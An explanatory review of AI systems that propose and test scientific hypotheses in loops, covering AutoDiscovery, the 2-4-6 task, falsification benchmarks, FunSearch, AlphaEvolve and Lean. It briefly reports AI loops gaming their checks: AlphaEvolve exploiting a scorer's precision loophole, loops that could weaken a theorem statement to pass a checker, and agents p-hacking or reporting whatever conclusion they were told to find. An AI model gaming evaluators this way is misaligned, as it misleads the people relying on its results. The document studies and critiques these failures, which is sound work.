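# Closed-loop refinement of AI-generated hypotheses: when iteration corrects errors and when it entrenches them

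## How a closed hypothesis loop works

In a closed hypothesis loop, a machine proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and uses the result to generate the next one. Today the hypotheses usually come from a large language model (LLM) inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that prompts the model, runs its tools and returns the results. The idea is older than LLMs. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to discriminate between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and then adjusted the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and used each set of results to choose the next experiments.

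A closed loop can correct errors because a failed test can inform the next attempt. It also gives the system many chances at the same test, and a false hypothesis may pass on one of them. It is therefore worth checking whether another round makes the hypothesis more accurate or only more likely to pass.

### The steps of the loop

Suppose the question is why some tomato plants in a greenhouse give more fruit than others, and the loop has last year's records to work with. One round goes like this:

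1. Propose. The model writes a hypothesis: more water raises yield.
2. Derive a prediction. A claim about water in general has to become a claim about something measurable, for instance that the plants with above-average watering gave more fruit than the rest.
3. Test. An evaluator, meaning whatever tests the hypothesis and returns a result, compares the two groups.
4. Read the result. A fixed rule or a model turns the output into a verdict, which may be pass, fail or "no usable answer".
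5. Revise or stop. The model writes a revision (a new hypothesis, written with the failed one and its test result in view), or a stopping rule ends the run.

When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or the data may be wrong. For example, water may make no difference, or the watering log may be inaccurate. The system's next step depends on which of these it assumes.

Systems also differ in how they revise hypotheses and when they stop. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, describe HypoAgents, which revises the hypotheses whose support is most uncertain. It makes vague ones more specific, replaces strongly contradicted ones with alternatives, and merges uncertain ones that share a theme. It stops after a maximum number of rounds, or earlier if its overall uncertainty has nearly stopped changing.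 The system in *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the best-scoring hypothesis from all rounds and returns it once the score reaches a threshold or the budget runs out. Both stopping rules depend on the loop's own numbers, and a false hypothesis can satisfy either.

### AutoDiscovery, agent by agent

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, present a loop that starts from a data set and no research question. The user supplies the data, a description of them and a budget (500 hypotheses in the paper's experiments). Several agents, most of them the same LLM under different instructions, then pass work to one another:

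| Agent | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment Generator | the data description and earlier experiments with their results | a plan in plain language |
| Hypothesis Generator | the plan | a statement that predicts the outcome |
| Experiment Programmer | the plan, plus feedback after an error | Python code |
| Code Executor (ordinary software, no LLM) | the code | the printed output and an exit code |
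| Experiment Analyst | the output | an error flag and a short summary |
| Experiment Reviewer | the plan, code, output and summary | a verdict on whether the experiment followed the plan and gave a clear result |
| Experiment Reviser | the failed experiment and the Reviewer's comments | a new plan for the same hypothesis |
| Hypothesis Belief | the hypothesis, first alone and then with the results | "true" or "false", sampled many times |

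The plan comes before the hypothesis here, which reverses the first two steps of the greenhouse example. If the Analyst flags an error, the Programmer tries again, up to six attempts in all. If the Reviewer rejects the experiment, the Reviser gets one chance to redesign it.

To interpret the result, the system asks the LLM whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times before showing it the experiment and 30 times after (30 is the setting for GPT-4o, the model in the main experiments). It starts the count with one "true" vote and one "false" vote, then adds the LLM's answers. If 10 of the first 30 answers are "true", the estimated belief is 11/32, or 0.34. If 25 of the second 30 are "true", the estimate from both rounds combined is 36/62, or 0.58. The system counts this as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5.

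Pooling keeps some of the model's prior belief in the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 facts for and 25 against the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its belief fell from 0.96 to 0.51, as if it had no prior knowledge. Pooling the two sets of answers gave 0.74. A revised version from February 2026 replaces true-or-false answers with a five-grade scale and rewards larger shifts more.

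AutoDiscovery then uses surprise to guide its search. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to branches that have scored well but reserves some attempts for neglected ones. It closes the loop by giving the LLM the earlier experiments and results along a branch and having it write a new experiment, with a matching hypothesis, to extend that branch. The new hypothesis may refine its parent but doesn't have to, because the prompt explicitly allows experiments that have no direct relation to the previous one.

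*Introducing AutoDiscovery* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) describes an example in which the institute's web service analyzed breast-cancer data. One branch of the search led to the hypothesis that mutations in the gene TP53 are rarer than chance would predict among patients with mutations in another gene, PIK3CA. The system's degree of belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82 after the analysis, so the search went on to related hypotheses.

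A refuted hypothesis earns as much reward as a confirmed one if it changes the LLM's belief by the same amount, so the search has no built-in preference for confirmation. But the reward is based on a change in the LLM's answers, and a flawed analysis can change those answers too. Agarwal and colleagues had annotators check 175 experiments from one run. The annotators judged about 98% of the experiments valid and about 98% of the programs faithful to the plan. These results suggest that the experiments were carried out well, but they don't show whether the resulting hypotheses hold outside the data set.

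### Repairing the code and revising the claim

Neither of AutoDiscovery's retries changes the hypothesis. In one run on body-mass data, a program hit its time limit while refitting a model 100 times, and the Analyst suggested a smaller sample and fewer repetitions. This kind of failure provides no information about body mass. Programmers have long used the same cycle on ordinary software. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) defines a repair loop as one that generates, validates and repairs an artifact until it is correct or the attempts run out.

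Redesigning the experiment is riskier because it changes the test of the claim. The Reviser's prompt encourages analyses of a subset of the data, and choosing a subset after a first analysis went wrong gives the claim another chance to pass. The Reviewer's prompt partly guards against this by defining a successful experiment as one with clear results, whether or not they support the claim. If the LLM follows that instruction, an unwelcome result should not trigger a redesign.

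A loop revises a scientific claim only when it changes the hypothesis itself. *YouRA* (2026) describes another research agent, whose control logic separates such changes from other fixes. The agent makes a limited number of code repairs for local failures, retries the same hypothesis if an improvement still looks possible, and otherwise returns to the debate stage for a new hypothesis. Other systems revise hypotheses for reasons besides failed predictions. In *BioDisco* (2025), a refiner agent rewrites a biomedical hypothesis when a critic, also an LLM, gives it low marks for qualities such as novelty or verifiability.

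Iteration counts are hard to interpret without knowing what changed in each iteration. For example, AutoDiscovery can run a program six times, redesign the experiment and run the new program several more times, all without changing the hypothesis.

### Evaluators and their errors

Five kinds of evaluator appear in these loops:

- A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic.
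- A physical experiment, such as Adam's work with yeast, measures the world directly, with some noise.
- A simulator computes what would happen if its own model of the world were right.
- A data set allows a comparison between the prediction and existing records.
- An LLM acting as judge reads the hypothesis, sometimes with supporting literature, and returns a score or a preference.

Real systems mix them. In AutoDiscovery a data set supplies the statistics and an LLM decides what they imply.

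Most evaluators pass some false hypotheses (false positives) and reject some true ones (false negatives). If the loop stops as soon as a hypothesis passes, a false positive ends the search, so no later round can correct it. After a false negative the search continues, and a later round may recover the rejected hypothesis.

Where the evaluator uses data, it also matters which data the loop has used. The loop chooses its next step based on scores on validation data, so a good validation score partly reflects the choices made to get it. Held-out data play no part in those choices and are used only to score the final result.

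In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. The first run tested 100 hypotheses and marked 27 as positive, meaning that the analysis had raised the system's estimate of how likely they were to be true. The team judged none of the 27 clinically useful. An oncologist then wrote short comments on them, and a second run that used those comments tested 500 hypotheses and marked 108 as positive. One of these was that lobular tumours show higher activity in two immune-related genes than the more common ductal tumours.

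The team tested that hypothesis in METABRIC, a separate European cohort, by comparing 74 lobular with 696 ductal tumours of one subtype. Median activity was 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other, with p-values just above 0.03 (differences this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the tumour types did not differ). The effect is small, but it is in the predicted direction and comes from data not used to form the hypothesis. A further test on tissue gives weaker support for this hypothesis because it compared lobular tumours with healthy breast tissue and included no ductal tumours. Majumder and colleagues lacked the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and expect some of them to be wrong. GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data* reports that the paper is a preprint.

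### Three ways to end in a pass

In the greenhouse example, suppose the evaluator scores each hypothesis by the share of variation in yield it accounts for, with a pass mark of 0.60. Three separate runs each end with a score of 0.64.

In the first run, "more water raises yield" fails with 0.20. The output shows that the well-watered plants did poorly only in the shaded rows, and the model revises the claim: water raises yield in full sun. The next year the grower gives extra water to half of the sunny plants, chosen at random, and those plants bear more fruit. This is a genuine correction. The revision used the failure to reach a hypothesis more likely to be true than a fresh attempt would be, and it survived a test that had no part in making it. (A fresh attempt from the original question, without sight of earlier ones, is called resampling.)

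The second run tries pot colour, seed supplier and the weekday of planting, and the fifteenth idea, shelf height, passes with a score of 0.64. The earlier failures did not inform that idea, so the run was repeated guessing until one guess happened to pass. Shelf height may matter, but the pass is weak evidence for it because any of the fifteen ideas could have passed by chance.

The third run begins with a hypothesis about a brand of fertiliser, which scores 0.20. The model removes some plants it labels atypical, then restricts the claim to the south side of the greenhouse, and the score rises to 0.64. But the grower had used that brand mostly on the sunniest bench, so the apparent effect came from the sun. This is an entrenched error, a false hypothesis that the loop keeps from round to round, often with growing confidence.

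Someone who sees only the final 0.64 cannot tell which run produced it. With a full log of attempts, they could see the problem with the second run and would have reason to doubt the third. If the grower kept the same brand on the same bench, a second year of records would not be enough to refute the third run's hypothesis, and someone would have to move the fertiliser to another bench to test it.

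### The dispute over rising scores

Builders of these systems report scores that improve with iteration or with better search. An LLM judge's ratings rose by 116.3 points over 12 rounds of HypoAgents, and AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprising results than competing search methods across 21 data sets under the same budget. The builders attribute these scores to the loop's use of earlier results, which a single attempt lacks. Agarwal and colleagues measured surprise with an LLM but also checked with people who had master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields, who found 67% of the surprising results surprising too. These ratings don't show whether the results were true, because a false result can surprise people as easily as a true one.

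Critics object to treating a hypothesis's score as evidence that it is true. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that when an agent tries many analyses until a claim looks supported, the result resembles a passed software test but is much weaker evidence. An agent analysing biological data can keep changing how it cleans the data and which statistical test it runs, but it has no direct access to the experiments that could show the claim is false. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it p-hacking when an agent selects among many tests, metrics or random seeds and presents the one that clears the threshold. It adds that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded. AutoDiscovery does better on record-keeping, since its users can inspect every hypothesis along with its code and result.

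*Searching for What Matters* (2026) generates artificial data sets from hidden causal models containing 351 planted mechanisms, then checks each proposed hypothesis by intervening on the hidden model. Only 21% of AutoDiscovery's distinct proposals held up, compared with 47% for the paper's own agent, HypAgent. The benchmark is somewhat harsh on AutoDiscovery, which seeks surprising patterns, because it requires causal claims with effect sizes correct to within 10%. HypAgent has a refinement stage that narrows a broad idea to specific conditions and checks for confounders (other variables that could explain the pattern). When the researchers removed this stage, the unsupported share of HypAgent's proposals rose from 53% to 84%. Further work on a hypothesis can therefore make it more accurate, even when the loop has no access to the hidden model used to judge it. Because the refinement stage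 both rewrites hypotheses and screens out weak ones, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from revision.

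## Choosing tests that could prove the hypothesis wrong

A loop can correct a false hypothesis only if it runs a test that the hypothesis fails. In the greenhouse, the claim that more water raises yield failed because last year's records happened to include shaded plants. A system that chooses its own tests may never check the claim on shaded plants, so the claim would pass every test without becoming more accurate.

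### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic demonstration of this problem in 1960. People had to find a hidden rule, "any three numbers in increasing order", starting from one example that fitted it, 2-4-6. They proposed triples of their own, and an experimenter told them whether each one fitted. They could announce a guess whenever they liked.

Suppose a player guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8-10-12. The answer is yes, as it would be for 20-22-24 or 100-102-104, because every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. No number of such tests can expose the error. Testing 1-2-3 would, because the answer is yes even though the triple doesn't fit the guess.

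*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Wason's results. Of his 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule, but only 6 had it right at their first announcement. Those 6 ran 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for each test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek support for one's own beliefs. In a loop it can build up, as each round strengthens the commitment to a hypothesis that the tests could not have refuted. This growing commitment can be called "confirmation drift" (not an established technical term), whether it comes from choosing favourable tests or from reading results favourably.

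### When a test that fits the guess can refute it

It would be easy to conclude that a good investigator always tests cases that the current guess rules out. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that this is wrong. As Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, explain, Klayman and Ha distinguished positive tests, which the investigator expects to fit the guess, from negative tests, which the investigator expects not to fit. Which kind can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the truth. If the truth is "any rising numbers", the possibilities are:

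| Guess compared with the truth | Example of a guess | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | any rising numbers | none | none |
| Too narrow | even numbers rising by two | none | 1-2-3 (answer: yes) |
| Too broad | any three different numbers | 3-2-1 (answer: no) | none |
| Partly overlapping | any three even numbers | 6-4-2 (answer: no) | 1-2-3 (answer: yes) |
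| No overlap | falling numbers | 3-2-1 (answer: no) | 1-2-3 (answer: yes) |

A player who has seen 2-4-6 should never reach the last row, since that triple already contradicts the guess.

Suppose extra water helps all tomato plants, but the hypothesis is that it helps only those in full sun. Watering more sunny plants can't reveal the mistake, so someone has to water shaded ones. If instead extra water helps only plants in full sun and the hypothesis is that it helps all of them, positive tests (tests of cases where the hypothesis predicts an effect) work well, because the prediction is wrong for any shaded plant. The investigator doesn't know in advance which situation applies, which is a reason to test both cases where the hypothesis predicts an effect and cases where it doesn't.

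### Measuring what a test can reveal

Information theory gives a more general way to choose a test. If several hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about which one is true, in bits, is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). The information a test yields is how much it should reduce this uncertainty, on average over its possible results.

Take two hypotheses, "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers", each with probability ½. The uncertainty is 1 bit. Three tests compare as follows:

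- 8-10-12: both hypotheses predict yes. The answer leaves both at ½, so the test yields 0 bits.
- 1-2-3: the first predicts no and the second predicts yes. Either answer eliminates one of them, so the test yields 1 bit.
- 3-2-1: both predict no. The test yields 0 bits.

The last case is a negative test for both hypotheses, but it is still useless. A test is informative when the hypotheses under consideration predict different results, and trying to refute one hypothesis does not guarantee this. A loop therefore needs at least one alternative to its leading hypothesis to choose informative tests. Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses.

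The calculation assumes that the evaluator is always right. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the test of 1-2-3 yields only about 0.53 bits, so the loop would need to repeat the test. The calculation also assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true. If the real rule were "any three different numbers", the test of 1-2-3 would eliminate the first hypothesis, and the loop would assign a probability of 1 to the second, which is also false.

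### Language models in Wason's game

Jhaveri and colleagues had LLMs play a version of the 2-4-6 task. In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guess was right. The test set had 80 games, made from four groups of four rules and five starting triples per group. Every starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "never rising", "all positive" and "contains a prime", so the model has to run tests to tell them apart. A game counted as a success if any of the guesses was right, even if the model later dropped it.

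The main measure of bias was the ratio of tests that the current guess rules out (incompatible) to tests that it allows (compatible). A ratio of 0.14 means one incompatible test for about every seven compatible ones. The study counts 11 models because it ran three of its eight distinct models in two modes. In "thinking" mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Without special prompting, success ranged from 6% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

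Gemini was right before any testing in 9% of games, so nearly all its successes came from later rounds of the loop. GPT-4o was right in 11% of games, always on its first guess, so its 45 rounds of testing and revising produced no more successes.

Biased testing is only part of the explanation, however. The three Qwen3 models did better in thinking mode even though their tests became more one-sided:

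| Model | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Better first guesses account for about half of the smallest model's gain but none of the gain in the two larger models. Qwen3-32B's first guess was right less often with thinking on (15%) than with it off (23%), but later rounds added 26 percentage points with thinking on, compared with 10 with it off. With thinking on, the model may have drawn better conclusions from the answers it got.

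The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bad testing. If the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", the test 8-6-4 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point, but keep Wason's measure because they consider their hidden rules generally broad.

### Prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the player is told to pick a feature of an example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In Dual-Goal, the player must describe two hidden rules instead of one. Triples that fit the original rule are called DAX, and the rest are called MED. A triple that would have received a "no" is now an example of MED, which the player is also trying to describe.

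The paper's main result is that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, figures that match the averages for the six thinking-mode runs. In the other five runs, average success was 19% without such prompts, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. The effect also depended on the kind of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini's success rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers.

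Less biased testing may not have produced all of the improvement. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37). In other cases the prompt made the model reason longer. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote about 1,700 tokens per turn instead of 1,100, and the extra reasoning might have helped by itself.

A further experiment reduced the role of lucky guessing by giving three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, described as equally likely, and only four tests. Across starting triples, a higher ratio still went with more success, but the rank correlation was modest (0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose only from 77% to 79% for the other. This would be expected if many of the added tests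 were like 3-2-1 in the example above, incompatible with the guess but unable to distinguish it from rival rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the habit into the models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on test turns that the same models had produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then removed the prompt. In the number game, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

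They tested whether the training transferred to two other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children, certain objects switch on a machine when placed on it, and the player must identify the objects and the rule. The larger model improved from 57% to 77%, while the smaller one hardly changed (32% to 34%). The second task gave the models hard mathematics problems and up to five retries, telling them each time only that their answer was wrong. The smaller model improved from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while the larger model's gains were not statistically significant. The mathematics result is only weak evidence about choosing tests, because the models didn't choose any in that task.

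### A benchmark where confirming tests cannot help

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with categories of things. In one of their games, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and must find out what the three have in common, which is that they are animals. The player has 20 turns. On each turn, it either proposes three more items, along with its current hypothesis, or makes a formal guess. Twelve LLMs played 100 games each.

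The best player, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the answer in 75% of games. GPT-OSS-120B reached 68%, and the best model without extended reasoning reached 41%. GPT-5-Nano won only 12% despite having extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, the share of positive tests correlated with success at −0.779, so models that mostly tried to confirm their hypotheses won less often. The pattern also appears within single models. For example, 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50% in the games it lost.

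Each LLM also played the oracle, which answers the player's tests, so wrong answers could have caused some failures. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of the answers. Most models were right 85–95% of the time, and games with a known oracle error succeeded about as often as the others.

The correlation is strong partly because Bertolazzi and colleagues drew each game's three starting items from a subcategory of the answer, such as vertebrates when the answer was animals. The player's first hypothesis therefore tends to be too narrow, and as long as it is, every positive test gets a yes. For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the test turns. The researchers chose this design because they see a parallel with the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of relativity.

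Many LLMs run too few negative tests in games that they can hardly win without them, but this result doesn't show that research agents in general should prefer negative tests. HypAgent, for instance, starts from broad ideas and narrows them. When a hypothesis is too broad, positive tests are the ones that can expose the error.

Some failures had little to do with the choice of tests. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Lost games also contained more hypotheses that partly overlapped with the answer. Llama-4-Maverick relied on repeated guessing, with an average of almost seven formal guesses per game, and 82% of its tests were positive. This strategy is possible when the evaluator tells the model whether each guess is correct, because each guess is then also a test.

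### The falsification-first proposal

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak go further than asking for more balanced tests and propose that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail. Each result would come with evidence of a serious attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis, or another one, would propose alternative explanations and run checks that should overturn the conclusion if it came from a confounder, a biased sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers could use their own agents to test it.

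The argument is that AI agents reduce the time needed to test a claim. Researchers have long known that they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check took time they could have spent writing the paper. An agent that produces supporting analyses in very little time can attempt refutations quickly too, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can support a chosen conclusion. They told Agent A to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and Agent B to find no such link. They suggested a different kind of analysis to each agent and told it to try one more if the first gave the unwanted answer. Both agents reported the result they had been told to find. Agent A found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower, on a 27-point scale, for every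 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). Agent B found that they were 0.005 points higher for the same increase, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

Agent A's estimate lies inside Agent B's interval, so the two results are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect an association of that size, so it did not refute the association. This is a problem for the proposal itself, because an agent told to disprove a claim has as much freedom as one told to support it, and it can appear to refute a true claim by running a weak test. A failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only if the test would probably have found the effect had it been there.

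If a confounder is missing from the data, an adversarial agent may suspect it but can't rule it out through further analysis. Fa and Culjak accept this limit and want agents to design new experiments as well. The cost argument is weaker for experiments, since an agent can design one cheaply but someone still has to pay for the laboratory work.

### Whether seeking refutation helps newer models

Recent experiments suggest that telling agents to look for contrary evidence is not enough. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built fictional worlds of 19–29 short documents and had agents answer questions by searching them. In some runs the user started by suggesting a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not lower it for Anthropic's Opus 5.

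The agents went wrong at different stages. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the wrong suggestion, its searches were 41 points less likely to return any document that supported the right answer, which resembles Wason's players choosing tests that fit their guess. GLM-5's searches returned such documents as often as without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. GLM-5 was ignoring evidence it already had, a separate problem that better searches would not have fixed. In trials they describe as exploratory, Xiao and Yu also told agents to seek counter-evidence or read both sides. The agents sometimes opened more of the opposing documents but became less accurate.

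Tasks closer to science give a mixed picture too. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested agents in simulated laboratories. The agent runs experiments on a hidden mechanism, either an altered law of physics or the rate of an enzyme reaction, and submits a formula. One version runs a plain loop of reasoning and experiments. Another also runs falsification tests on its hypothesis before submitting it, and learns whether each one passed. The table gives the share of correct formulas:

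| Model | Physics, plain loop | Physics, with falsification tests | Enzymes, plain loop | Enzymes, with falsification tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 67.9% |

Falsification tests helped the weakest performer on enzymes and hurt the strongest. One possible reason is that all versions had the same experimental limits, so using experiments to try to refute hypotheses left fewer for finding the formula. Another is that a badly designed test can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, and an agent that is usually right has more correct answers to abandon. Yu and colleagues don't separate these explanations. They also adapted the falsification method themselves, as a baseline for their own system, EpiCompass.

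EpiCompass did better than both versions in all six comparisons. It records which observations support or conflict with each hypothesis, considers four candidates whenever it proposes a new hypothesis, and checks the final answer against its rivals. This is closer to the two-hypothesis calculation above than to trying to disprove a single favoured hypothesis. But the system changes several things at once, so its results don't show how much the choice of experiments contributed.

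There is less evidence from real scientific data. The falsification method in the table comes from POPPER, an agent framework that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER matched bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training at validating hypotheses and took a fraction of the time. It also limits the rate of false positives across a sequence of tests. Even so, it can find a statistically significant link between a gene and its activity in one type of blood cell and wrongly conclude that there is evidence of regulation. POPPER's tests only analyze existing databases, so it cannot follow up such a result with an experiment on the cells.

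## Exact checkers and physical experiments as the test

Even a well-chosen test corrects a hypothesis only if the evaluator returns the right result. When one LLM writes a hypothesis and another judges it, both may have learned the same mistake from similar training text, and a simulator can contain errors of its own. The result of a program that counts points, or of an experiment that heats powder in a furnace, does not depend on what an LLM has read. The strongest case for iteration comes from loops that use evaluators like these.

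### Evolving programs against an exact scorer

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, looks for mathematical objects by having an LLM write programs that build them. One of its problems concerned cap sets, which are sets of grid points that contain no line. Each coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all equal or all different. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

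The search goes like this:

1. People write a fixed program that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The score is the size of the finished set.
2. The LLM writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The starting version is trivial.
3. FunSearch picks two functions from its pool, favouring high scores, and shows them to the LLM in order of score. The LLM writes a new version.
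4. The scorer runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it crashes or runs out of time, and otherwise adds it to the pool with its score.
5. The pool consists of separate groups that evolve independently, so one early success can't take over. From time to time FunSearch empties the weaker half of the groups and restarts each from a good program in a surviving group.

After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first results LLM-driven systems achieved on open problems.

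In the greenhouse, the fifteenth idea could have passed by chance. An invalid cap set can't, because the program checks every point it adds. A set of 512 points without a line is a cap set even if FunSearch found it by luck. With an exact scorer, learning from earlier attempts affects how fast the loop finds an answer, but not whether the answer is valid. Failing to find a set of 513 points doesn't prove that none exists.

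AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, evolves whole programs instead of one short function. An LLM receives earlier versions of the program with their scores and proposes edits to the code. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including one for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although a program that scores arrangements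 can't prove that no better one exists. The problems suited AlphaEvolve, which is designed mainly to find objects with good numerical properties. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

A scorer can also have loopholes. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, described an example on his blog. They wanted a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices. Their first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the differences between distances were too small for the scorer to detect. This is overfitting to the evaluator, in which the score rises without a matching rise in quality. A longer search makes it more likely, because selection keeps whatever scores well. Tao's remedy was to calculate with exact numbers, or with intervals certain to contain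 the true value, and to score the worst case. He wrote that making a scorer hard to exploit took considerable human effort.

### From checked cases to checked proofs

An exact scorer checks one object at a time, but many mathematical claims cover infinitely many objects. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped solve a problem of this kind that computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on. It concerns a network of m × m × m points with three one-way links leaving each point. The task is to divide the links into three closed tours that each visit every point once.

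Claude wrote and ran a series of test programs and arrived at a rule for odd values of m. Filip Stappers, who had given Claude the problem, ran the rule for all 50 odd values from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. His test left larger values unchecked, but Knuth then proved that the rule works for every odd m from 3 upwards. Claude had found solutions for only a few small even values of m, so Knuth's original note left the general even case open.

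Knuth wrote his proof for human readers, who have to check it themselves. A formal proof checker such as Lean automates that work. The author writes both the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless that program has a bug, it will reject any invalid step, whether the author is a person or an LLM and however many attempts failed first.

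The checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement expresses what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who formalizes "a − b is never negative" with natural numbers will get a valid proof of a claim that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Lean will accept a proof that every number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

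A loop that is allowed to rewrite the statement as well as the proof can pass the checker by making the claim easier. To prevent this, people can check the definitions and the statement, lock them before the search starts, and afterwards look for any axioms the proof added. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it still requires someone who understands the mathematics.

### Robin's two rounds of drug tests

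Most scientific hypotheses are about the physical world, so no proof can settle them. King argues that experiments have their own advantage because "nature is honest", meaning that the world may be hard to understand but isn't trying to mislead the investigator.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization, built Robin, a set of LLM agents that propose treatments and analyze laboratory results. *Robin* (2025) describes the system's work on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision. Robin used the literature to propose looking for drugs that help cells behind the retina clear debris better.

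In the first round, people tested Robin's suggested compounds on cultured cells. Robin analyzed the measurements and picked out Y-27632, which blocks enzymes called ROCK. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and the results pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats. In the second round, Robin used what it had learned to suggest more drugs. The best of all the compounds tested was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

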